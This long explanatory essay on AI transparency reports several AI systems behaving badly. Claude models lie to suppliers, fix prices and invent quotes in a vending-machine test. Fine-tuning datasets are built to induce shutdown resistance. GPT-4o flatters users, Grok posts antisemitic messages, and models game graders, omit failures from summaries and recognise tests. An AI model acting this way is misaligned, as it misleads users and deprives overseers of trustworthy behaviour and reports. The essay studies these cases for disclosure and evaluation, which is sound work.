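The weights determine the model's answer to any given question once the tester also fixes the system prompt, the temperature, the random seed for choosing words and the software. Changing the software can change the answer. When Google's engineers converted Ai2's initial, untrained weights to their own system, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token only 98.75% of the time. Two versions of a trained model would probably agree more often, because a trained model is usually more certain of the next word. But a single different word early in an answer can change everything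 after it, so a developer that wants others to reproduce its results exactly should also name the software and the numerical precision it used.

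## Claude Opus 4.7 and whether training data predict behaviour

Ai2 lets anyone download the text it used to train OLMo, while Anthropic describes the training data of its Claude models only in general terms. In May 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one part of Claude Opus 4.7's training had contributed to dishonesty. Readers can now compare what the company had told them about that training with its effect on the model.

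### The training that Anthropic removed

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. Six weeks later it published the system card (a report on a model's tests and safeguards) for the next version, Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting other AI agents that try to cheat or exploit it. Anthropic found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and removed it for Opus 4.8.

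The account appears in a passage about Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents. A model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. It has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, manage its stock and set prices. Its score is its final bank balance. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.7, the earlier Opus 4.6 and a more capable model called Mythos Preview had all used deceptive business practices, including forming price cartels, lying about paying refunds, and using control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these practices, Opus 4.8 used only price fixing, and less often.

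Anthropic's summary is slightly more favourable. In it, Anthropic says Andon Labs found no clear instances of the concerning behaviour discussed in other recent system cards. But Andon Labs' own post includes an example of Opus 4.8 fixing prices while apparently well aware of what it was doing.

Opus 4.8 also made less money than Opus 4.7. Anthropic ran each model at two effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts.

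| Effort setting | Opus 4.7, final balance | Opus 4.8, final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | −27% |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 | −73% |

Anthropic says Opus 4.8 did worse because it fell for scammers more easily and negotiated worse deals. At the max setting there was probably another cause, since Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7. The test software therefore had to condense the model's record of earlier events more than twice as often, which makes it harder to remember a supplier's prices. The 27% drop at the high setting is therefore probably a better guide to how much the removed training had helped the business.

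Anthropic does not disclose how or when it found the problem, or how large the effect was. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, write that the effect was discovered after deployment, but they cite only the system card, which gives no date. The card also doesn't mention a controlled comparison between two copies of the model that differed only in the business training. Opus 4.8 may differ from Opus 4.7 in other ways. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview behaved much like Opus 4.7, but Anthropic does not state whether they had received the same training.

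Outsiders therefore have to take Anthropic's word for the cause. The claim is credible because the company can see its own training and had little to gain by admitting that it had made a product less honest. But the admission is easy to miss, since Anthropic put it on page 109 of the card and left it out of both the executive summary and the list of key findings on alignment.

Deception returned in later Claude models. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier it had a lower quote from a competing distributor, much as Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had done. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Claude Opus 5 had also invented competitors' quotes. Opus 5 broke 11 truces with other businesses, compared with two for a GPT model.

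Anthropic was working on new training that would improve business skills while keeping the model honest when it published the Opus 4.8 card. The later deception may have come from that new training, from a return of the old training or from something else. Outsiders would need to know what was in the training to tell these explanations apart.

### What Anthropic had told readers about the data

The Opus 4.8 card has a short section on training data. Anthropic used a proprietary mix of public web content, datasets (some of them private) and synthetic data from other models. It removed duplicates and filtered the data in other ways. Its web crawler follows websites' instructions about which pages it may collect and does not enter password-protected pages. After pre-training, the model went through "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" to make it an assistant that fits the values in Claude's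 constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

The wording for Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its system cards, is nearly the same. An unofficial Chinese translation of the full card, *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版* (2026), also does not mention business training in its section on training data.

The training data descriptions for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 show that a disclosure item can be true but uninformative. Anthropic used almost the same words for both models, yet Opus 4.7 lied about refunds in the vending test and Opus 4.8 did not. The descriptions were too general to mention the part of the training that made the difference.

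Other statements about Opus 4.7 would have led readers to expect a more honest model. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported low rates of deception and flattery and said the model was more honest than Opus 4.6. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a detailed review of the card by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, repeated the finding that Opus 4.7 was more honest than Opus 4.6 but well below Mythos Preview. He described Opus 4.7's training as "the standard Anthropic training things, in the standard ways".

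These honesty results may well have been correct. An average over many kinds of questions can improve while one kind of behaviour gets worse. For example, a model can become better at admitting that it doesn't know a historical date and still lie to a supplier to get a lower price.

If Anthropic had added one sentence saying that Opus 4.7's training included running businesses and dealing with agents that tried to cheat it, many readers would have thought of bluffing, because a negotiator who invents a rival offer often gets a better deal. If the training rewarded profit, it would have strengthened any lie that increased profit. Anthropic has not described the rewards, so this explanation is a guess, but even a guess would have given testers a reason to check how the model negotiates.

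Anthropic can disclose details about training without publishing its data. Mowshowitz notes that the Opus 4.7 card reported that an error exposed the model's written reasoning to the training signal in 7.8% of training episodes. A model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good to whoever checks it. The 7.8% figure does not show how much the model learned to do this, but it gives readers a specific reason to interpret the model's reasoning carefully.

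The Opus 4.8 card also contains a "training data review", which covers the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, not the text it learned from. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts and had Opus 4.7 summarise them and look for anything surprising or concerning. In roughly 0.1% of episodes, Opus 4.8 considered how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Such a result is more informative than a list of data sources. If lying to suppliers earned rewards in Opus 4.7's business training, a review of those transcripts could have shown it.

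### Ordinary-looking data with unexpected effects

Publishing the business training might not have been enough, because people often fail to foresee how a dataset will change a model. Researchers have found several cases in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject changed its behaviour elsewhere. Models fine-tuned on computer code with security flaws behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Other models, fine-tuned on outdated names of birds, answered questions as if it were the 19th century.

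Ye and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, thought there were too few of these cases to test any theory about them. They counted only dozens, which people had either made by hand or found by accident. They therefore built an automated search for datasets that look like normal training material but have an effect readers would not expect.

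The search targeted eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and answering as if in the 19th century. Each dataset had about 150 prompts with responses. In one version, a language model starts with short descriptions of possible datasets, such as a set of questions about financial advice, and writes a dataset from each. The researchers' software fine-tunes a small model on each dataset and measures how often the target behaviour appears. Other language models judge how natural the dataset looks and how hard its effect is to predict. The software keeps the descriptions with the best scores, makes small changes to them and repeats the process. Ye and colleagues also used three other methods, which rewrite or filter existing datasets.

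Together, the four methods produced 9,119 candidate datasets. A stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8, checked the fine-tuned models' answers and confirmed the effect for 6,575 of them. One of the confirmed datasets contains everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

The 6,575 datasets include some with predictable effects. The final selection required only that a dataset increase the target behaviour, and Ye and colleagues kept the predictable ones so that the collection would vary in difficulty. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 acted as auditors, each examining a dataset and then choosing from a list of behaviours. All three missed the target for 20% of the collection, or about 1,300 datasets. In a separate test without a list, another model was allowed four guesses per dataset, and none matched the target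 for 19% of the datasets.

Most of the effects also occurred in other models. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five more models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, on every dataset. For 72% of the datasets, the target behaviour increased in all five. The share was 84% where auditors had predicted the effect and 53% where none had. So the effects seem to depend largely on the data, which is encouraging for predicting behaviour from published data.

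### How well people and models predicted the effects

Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine learning researchers to predict the effects of datasets drawn from a sample of 64. For each dataset, participants read the training examples and picked one of the eight behaviours. The team excluded four people who had missed the effect of an intentionally obvious dataset. The remaining 21 made 168 predictions.

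The team found after the study that many datasets caused more than one of the eight behaviours. In the main results, it therefore counted a prediction as correct if the dataset caused the predicted behaviour, a standard that a random guess would meet half the time. Under a stricter rule, only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counts.

| What counts as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
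|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight behaviours that the dataset caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the target behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The researchers did slightly better than chance under both rules. With 168 predictions, the margin of error for the 63% is about seven percentage points.

The looser rule inflates everyone's score. About 67% of the datasets in the study increased resistance to shutdown, so a person who gave that answer every time would have outscored the researchers. When GPT-5.6 Sol did not name the target, it usually chose resisting shutdown, and most of its correct answers in those cases came from this choice. Ye and colleagues think that fine-tuning made the small model more willing to discuss shutdown, where it had previously given disclaimers or standard refusals. If so, many datasets would have this effect whatever their content. The stricter rule is therefore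 a better measure of whether a reader understood what was special about a dataset, and under that rule GPT-5.6 Sol was right almost three times as often as the researchers.

People might do better with more time. The median participant spent 2.6 minutes on each dataset, and in about two-thirds of cases participants looked only at the ten examples shown by default. A professional auditor would read more, but companies' datasets are much larger than 150 examples, and the auditor would not have a list of eight possible answers.

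There are other reasons not to apply these percentages directly to a commercial model. All the datasets are synthetic, and the tests were single questions, not long conversations or tasks. Many effects were modest. A dataset qualified if it raised the behaviour above the range expected by chance and at least three answers showed it. Some effects did not reappear when the team fine-tuned another copy of the model on the same data. The study also doesn't show how often ordinary training data have surprising effects, because the team searched for datasets that would fool a reader.

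It is uncertain whether Opus 4.7 is an example of ordinary-looking data with a surprising effect, as Ye and colleagues present it. Nobody outside Anthropic has seen the business training, and a link between hard bargaining and lying is much less surprising than one between bird names and the 19th century. Anthropic refers to "training environments", which suggests tasks with rewards, whereas the experiments by Ye and colleagues used example answers. With a task, a reader has to consider which actions earn a reward as well as what the text contains.

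However, developers and outside reviewers can use a language model as an easy first check on training data, since the one in the study picked the right behaviour from eight options more than half the time. Reviewers can then test the fine-tuned model for the predicted behaviour, although a dataset that gets no warning may still lead to unwanted behaviour.

### Predicting an effect from a model's activations

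Researchers have also tried to predict the effects of training data without having a person or a language model interpret it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, started with datasets that contain no visible sign of the preference they teach. Training on one of them made a model more likely to name the panda as its favourite animal, even though keyword searches, human reviewers and language models had removed anything related to pandas.

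The researchers run the original model on the training examples and record its activations at the end of each one. They average these activations and add a multiple of the average to the model's activations while it answers test questions, without changing its weights. They reason that the average contains faint traces of what the data would teach, so adding it should push the model in roughly the direction that training would.

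These results are for Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. Each figure is the share of answers that named the animal, person or place in question.

| Preference in the data | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method came close for pandas and the UK. For Reagan it correctly predicted an increase, but only to 22%, and the trained model named Reagan almost every time. For New York City it predicted an increase, but mentions fell. Training on ordinary data without the hidden preference also reduced mentions of New York, to 0.8%, so the drop probably came from fine-tuning in general. Wang and colleagues call this an anomaly and leave it for future work.

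Keyword searches and a language model's reading of the data predicted 0% in every case. The researchers had already used the same kinds of screening to clean the data, so this result was expected and is weaker evidence against these methods than it seems. It does show that a model can still have a preference related to a topic when its developer truthfully reports screening the data for that topic.

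The good predictions may also depend partly on hindsight. The method requires choosing how strongly to add the average, and the right strength varies by model and task. Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A developer that had not yet trained the model would not know which prediction was best. In one test with four examples from the Reagan data, raising the strength from 2 to 3 changed the prediction from 17.6% to 0%, because the model began to produce nonsense.

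Wang and colleagues also measured how often the model gave unsafe answers to prompts designed to provoke them. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions that did not mention safety raised the rate from 40.75% to 44.85%, while the method predicted 52.10%. Training on insecure code raised it to 45.40%, and training on secure code raised it to 47.85%. That gap is small and may be due to chance. Even so, a reviewer who approved only the secure code would not have made this model safer.

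For pandas, the prediction took about seven and a half minutes on one chip, and fine-tuning took 42 minutes. Someone with the data and the model could fine-tune the model and look at the result. The time saved would matter more for a large commercial model, but Wang and colleagues tested the method on datasets in which every example had the hidden preference. They expect prediction to be harder with company data, which mix many sources.

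### The same numbers with different training settings

Training settings can determine whether a dataset has an unexpected effect. The clearest evidence comes from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text, even though the text never mentions the trait. In the standard experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves a particular animal, such as the cat, and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard anything that isn't a number and train a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes names the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

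Nobody could predict this by reading the numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning also depends on how the student is trained. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a much smaller set of new ones. A setting called the rank controls how many weights it adds.

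In Qwen2.5-7B, the model that Nief and colleagues used most, the preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both preferences were weak or absent at much lower or higher ranks, and they disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the original weights. No preference for dolphins appeared at any rank, and another model, Llama 3.1, did not pick up preferences this way.

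The system prompt, a short instruction placed before each exchange, also mattered. The researchers used it to tell the model that it was Qwen or ChatGPT, or left it out, and their choice could differ between training and testing. For rank 8, the table shows how often the student mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. The original model mentioned them 8.9% of the time.

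| System prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

A student model trained with the ChatGPT prompt mentioned wolves in nearly every answer when it was given that prompt again, and almost never when it was given the Qwen prompt. A tester who used only the Qwen prompt would have concluded that training on the numbers had no such effect. The developer would therefore have to disclose the system prompt it used in training, and testers would have to try the prompts that companies use in their products.

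Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. That seems right for the open-weight models they tested. Earlier researchers had found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not publish details of its fine-tuning procedures, so Nief and colleagues could not tell whether the same explanation applied to those models and concentrated on open ones.

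Their finding also raises the question of whether the effects of the 6,575 datasets would occur with full fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues found all the datasets by fine-tuning with LoRA and used the same recipe to test them on other models, so their tests show only that many of the effects carry over from one model to another. Wang and colleagues did find unexpected changes in unsafe answers with full fine-tuning, but these were only a few percentage points.

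### From a summary to data and settings

Developers can disclose training at three levels, each of which would have given readers of the Opus 4.7 card a very different way to check the model's honesty. With a prose summary, readers depend on the developer to mention whatever matters. Anthropic's summary did not do this, but with little extra work Anthropic could name each major part of post-training, explain what it rewarded, and report any measured effect on honesty. Anthropic's short passage about the business training is more useful than its section on data sources because it links a particular kind of training to a particular result.

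If Anthropic had published the training data, including the tasks and the model's attempts at them, a reader could have looked for negotiations in which the model lied and counted how often those attempts earned a high reward. A language model could have searched the rest for other behaviours to test. This would have produced good leads if the lies were visible in the transcripts, but few if the effect was as well hidden as the preference for wolves in a list of numbers. Either way, the finished model might not have behaved as its training examples suggested.

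To check Anthropic's claim about the cause, an outsider would need the data, a copy of the model from before the business training, and the training settings, including the training method, system prompts and reward rules. The outsider could then train one copy with the business tasks and another without them, repeat both runs with several random seeds, and compare how often the models lied to suppliers. Ai2 publishes enough to run this kind of experiment on Olmo 3. For a model like Opus 4.7, the experiment would probably be expensive, and Anthropic would have to release the weights or run it for the outsider.

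Researchers can discover that a model lies without its developer's data or settings. Andon Labs used neither when it discovered the false claims about refunds. It gave the models a simulated business in which dishonesty could be profitable.

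## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the reporting of changes

Andon Labs could link its findings to Opus 4.7 because Anthropic gives each release of Claude its own number. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with one that flattered users, but kept the name GPT-4o. The company withdrew the new model within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

### How the update passed its tests

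OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. (In language models, sycophancy means flattery and excessive agreement.) The company had wanted to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive, but had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation and described worse effects than flattery. The model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

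During reinforcement learning, OpenAI uses several reward signals to rate the model's answers on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

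An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.3 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favours the honest answer. Adding users' ratings at half weight brings the totals to 0.95 for the honest answer and 1.05 for the flattering one, so training favours flattery. The preference flips at a weight of one third, so a reader who knew that OpenAI had added users' ratings, but not their weight, could not have worked out which answer training would favour.

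Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the new signal. It was more definite about its pre-launch checks.

| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model | Users seemed to like it |
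| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for flattery | None |

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for earning a thumbs-up. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as tailoring their answers to "exploit quirks in the human evaluators", and a trial that relies on similar evaluators is unlikely to expose this behavior.

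The expert testers came closest to finding the problem, although none explicitly reported flattery and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good scores. It launched the model and later called this the wrong decision. Its researchers had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discouraged flattery. But no test in the launch process measured whether the model flattered users.

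OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its launch process and to treat problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also admitted that it had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. It said it would announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

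The promised announcements would not have warned anyone in April, because OpenAI did not know that the model flattered users, and even a complete list of known limitations would have left flattery out. The promise of new tests is more valuable, but OpenAI did not commit to publishing their results with each update.

### Recalibrating an equation and retraining a chatbot

TRIPOD+AI has two items on updating, both for studies that evaluate an existing model. Item 12f requires a description of any updating "arising from the model evaluation". Item 24 requires the results of that updating, "including the updated model and subsequent performance".

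These items work well for the invented pneumonia equation. When the second hospital reports its new intercept of −6.5, readers can recalculate any patient's risk and see that the other coefficients have not changed. A new comparison of predicted and actual deaths then shows whether the correction worked.

Retraining a language model can change any of its behaviours, including ones the developer did not intend to change. OpenAI could have answered item 12f truthfully by reporting a new reward signal, changes to memory and fresher data. Under item 24, it could have reported good offline scores and a successful trial with users. Readers would not have learned from these answers that the new model flattered people, because a chatbot's developer can choose which behaviours to report as "subsequent performance".

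The other half of item 24, the updated model itself, would have been more useful. If OpenAI had offered outsiders dated copies of both models before the switch, a tester could have described 500 foolish plans to each and counted how often it praised them. Suppose the old model praised 5% of the plans and the new one 12%. The difference would be about four times its standard error, far too large to attribute to chance. The tester would still have had to think of testing for flattery, so a developer should repeat the same broad set of behavioural tests at every update and publish all the results, including those that did not change.

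Item 12f would also need broader wording. It covers only changes prompted by an evaluation, while OpenAI updated GPT-4o to improve a product. The wording should also cover the system prompt, because OpenAI changed it while dealing with the flattery.

| April 2025 | What "GPT-4o" meant in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Before Thursday 24 | The earlier model |
| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 | The earlier or the new model, as the update spread |
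| Friday 25 to late Sunday 27 | The new model |
| Late Sunday 27 to Monday 28 | The new model with a changed system prompt |
| From Monday 28, for about 24 hours | The new or the earlier model, as OpenAI reversed the update |
| Afterwards | The earlier model |

A researcher who reported testing "GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025" could have tested any of these.

Developers may also disclose less about a new model than about its predecessor. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored 41 releases from 17 model families on 24 indicators of disclosure about pre-training. In 24 comparisons within families, scores fell more often than they rose, and some total scores held steady or rose even though particular facts were no longer disclosed. The sample was not representative, so the audit cannot show how common this is. But readers should not assume that an earlier model's description still applies to the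 new model, or that the new model is described as fully.

### What Grok's published instructions revealed

A company can change a chatbot's behaviour without retraining the model. Elon Musk's company xAI runs a chatbot, Grok, that replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted a series of antisemitic messages. In one, quoted by PolitiFact, it referred to "camps and worse" and called the approach effective.

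xAI blamed an update to code that runs before the model and described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and added outdated instructions to Grok's input, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. It stayed active for 16 hours. If xAI's account is right, a complete description of the model's training and weights would have been equally accurate before and during the incident.

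xAI looked for the cause by removing parts of Grok's instructions. Willison (2025) quotes the lines it identified as responsible. One line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put engagement above its core values and to go along with hateful posts earlier in a thread.

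Outsiders can run similar experiments when a company publishes its system prompts. xAI had published many of Grok's, and according to The Decoder, New York Times reporters used prompts from different dates to ask Grok 41 political questions through its API. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. By 6 July, xAI had added an instruction to give "politically incorrect" answers, and with that prompt Grok took a position. This is good evidence that the instructions affected the answers, but old prompts reproduce old behaviour exactly only if the API still runs the old model.

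However, the published prompt may differ from the one in use. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about political correctness appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI updated these by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically. Users cannot rely on asking the chatbot for its prompt instead. When a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, it replied that it could not show its prompt. Willison first took this for a deliberate restriction, then thought it might be a display fault.

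Even an accurate prompt leaves out behaviour that comes from training or from the chatbot's tools. Soon after the incident, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. The Decoder reported that its prompt did not tell it to do this, but told it to look for sources representing all sides. According to xAI, as quoted by Willison (2025), Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but knew that xAI had made it and so looked for the company's or Musk's views. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral joke in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". Someone who had read the prompt but did not know that Grok could search the web would have had little chance of predicting either behaviour.

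Removing an instruction may not restore the earlier behaviour either. In an earlier case, xAI had told Grok to shield Musk and Donald Trump from claims that they spread misinformation. After xAI deleted that instruction, Grok's answers to the same questions remained more guarded than they had been before it was added, according to The Decoder. The cause could have been another instruction, a change to the model or different search results, and readers could not tell which from the published prompt.

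### How often papers identify the model they tested

Researchers often fail to record which model they used, even when they could easily find out. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a large index of academic work for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 matching records, 18,574 tested a named model on a practical task in a field such as medicine, law, programming, education or scientific reasoning. They could obtain the full text of 4,766 and used a language model to extract the details, because reading so many papers by hand would have cost too much.

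| Information in the full text | Share of papers to which it applies |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether they switched on its reasoning mode | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether it could use tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2% |

The audit gives no overall figure for how many papers name the exact version. But the pair could place the main model on a scale of capability in 12,668 papers, and in 1,897 of these (15%) that model was given simply as "ChatGPT". They had the full text of 563 of the 1,897, and only 189 of those texts named a specific OpenAI model.

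The missing details also make the audit's main result uncertain. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best ones available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The median lag was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This figure treats an unspecified "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, an early model. Treating it instead as the best model then available in ChatGPT reduces the median lag to 2.21 points.

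Most papers also gave no test date, so the pair usually assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median lag was 3.52 points. Papers that report dates may differ in other ways, but the size of the lag clearly depends heavily on facts the papers left out. It seems safe to conclude that researchers tend to test older or weaker models, because the lag remained positive under every assumption.

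The disclosure rates are probably more reliable, since it is easier to tell whether a paper contains a date than to choose its main model. Two human coders agreed on the main model in only 72.3% of a sample of 177 papers. This was below the level at which they had planned to stop and revise their method, but they continued because a different calculation put agreement above it. The full texts came from free-to-read papers, which are not a random sample. The rates also depend on which journals are sampled. About 28% of the medical papers gave a test date, compared with the 50.9% that Ko and colleagues found in leading medical journals.

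Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, which they want other standards, including TRIPOD-LLM, to incorporate. Three items identify the model by its exact version, the provider and means of access, and the date. Three more place it among competing models and require a description of any comparison, for example with human experts. Five cover reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tools, surrounding software and prompts. The last two cover random sampling and whether the conclusions match the evidence.

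They suggest that journals reject a paper without review if it omits the exact version, the reasoning mode or a statement of what the tested model is meant to represent, such as the best AI available. They estimate that these details would take about two sentences. Their separate specification sets a different minimum, the version and the date, and they have not yet reconciled the two. The version and date are the better minimum for linking a result to a model. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found several papers that named a model such as GPT-4o without saying when they had used it.

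Researchers in other fields have reached similar conclusions. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires studies to report the exact model version, the configuration and the date. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) adds to this list any changes the researchers made to the released model, such as further training.

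### Why test results depend on the model's identity

To identify a chatbot fully, a developer or researcher has to record the model version, date, system prompt, settings and tools. This takes little extra work, because the developer needs most of this information to run the service and researchers can save it when they run their tests. A company that wants to keep its system prompt secret could publish a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes whenever the text does. Users would at least know when the prompt had changed.

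A model's version and date alone show almost nothing about its honesty, but readers need them to know whether a measured rate of flattery applies to the model they are using. If a tester had found on 23 April 2025 that GPT-4o in ChatGPT rarely praised bad plans, the result would have been correct, but a company that relied on it three days later, after the update, would have been misled. Readers need the version and date for the same reason when they use a description of post-training or a list of known faults.

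Repeating a test also requires access to the same model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that, as of 17 August 2026, ten of the 15 models named in the study could no longer be queried through the service it had used. One of them was Gemma 3 12B, whose weights Google has published, so researchers can still run it on their own machines.

Outsiders also have to trust the version label of a closed model. They can ask it the same questions at regular intervals and check whether the answers change, but they may miss a brief change. Grok's faulty instructions were active for 16 of the 168 hours in a week, so a short test at a random time each week would have had about a one in ten chance of catching them. For changes that brief, outsiders need the developer to publish a dated log.

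## System cards of 2026 and models that recognise tests

A test result describes only how a model behaved during the test, even if the report gives the model's exact version, date and system prompt. The performance entries in TRIPOD+AI rest on the assumption that the model will behave the same way in use. That assumption is safe for a sepsis model, which produces the same score from the same patient record whether or not a researcher is studying it. But a language model's output can depend on anything in its input, including signs that it is being tested. If it behaves better when those signs are present, its developer can publish accurate test results that are a poor guide to ordinary use.

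*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell, or tendency to suspect, that it is being tested. Developers now report on it in their system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, has more than 70 pages on alignment and describes in unusual detail how the company looked for bad behaviour and how far it trusts the results.

### An audit run by other models

Anthropic's broadest test is an automated behavioural audit, carried out mostly by language models. It starts with about 1,300 short scenario descriptions, most of them written by people. An investigator model turns each description into a simulated situation for Opus 4.8. The investigator writes the system prompt, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools Opus 4.8 tries to use. It can also insert replies that Opus 4.8 never gave, or rewind a conversation and try something else, so one session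 may contain dozens of conversations.

Two models, Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7, each work through the list as investigators, which gives about 2,600 sessions. The Opus 4.7 version lacks the usual safeguards against harmful requests, which makes it better at tempting another model to misbehave. In some sessions Opus 4.8 works on a real but isolated computer, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's own code and the beginning of a real employee's session.

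A model then scores each session on several dozen behaviours, with a maximum of 10. These are some of them:

| Subject | Examples of what the audit scores |
|---|---|
| Honesty | Deceiving the user, praising bad ideas, inventing the contents of a file, hiding its own careless work |
| Instructions | Ignoring an explicit constraint, taking drastic steps that nobody asked for, refusing harmless requests |
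| Misuse | Helping a user commit fraud or obtain weapons |
| The model's own initiative | Protecting itself from shutdown, favouring its developer, undermining its users' work |
| Reliability of the audit | Reasoning that doesn't match the answer, remarks about being in a test |

Opus 4.8 scored better than Opus 4.7 on most honesty measures and was less likely to ignore a user's explicit constraints. Anthropic considers Opus 4.8 roughly equal to Mythos Preview.

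The published scores are averages, which can hide rare but serious acts. Suppose one model scores 2 for deception in every session, while another scores 1 in eight of nine sessions and 10 in the ninth. Both average 2, but most users would much prefer the first. Anthropic could show the difference by also publishing how many sessions scored above, say, 7.

Anthropic does report how often something happened in some of the card's smaller tests. In one, it gave models the record of a partly failed programming session and asked for a summary of the work. Opus 4.8 left out important failures 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this a five-fold drop, but the percentages give a drop of about 7.5-fold, though the improvement is large either way. Anthropic warns that these sessions were shorter than many in which the problem occurs in practice, and that the model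 had not done the work it was summarising.

### What 2,600 sessions can rule out

An audit of 2,600 sessions drawn at random from real use could find no case of some bad act even if the act happens at a low rate. If it occurs in a fraction *p* of sessions, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n* for large samples.

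For 2,600 sessions, the limit is 3/2,600, or about 0.12%. At that rate, 10 million sessions of real use would contain about 11,500 bad acts. To lower the limit to one in a million, the audit would need about 3 million sessions with no bad acts.

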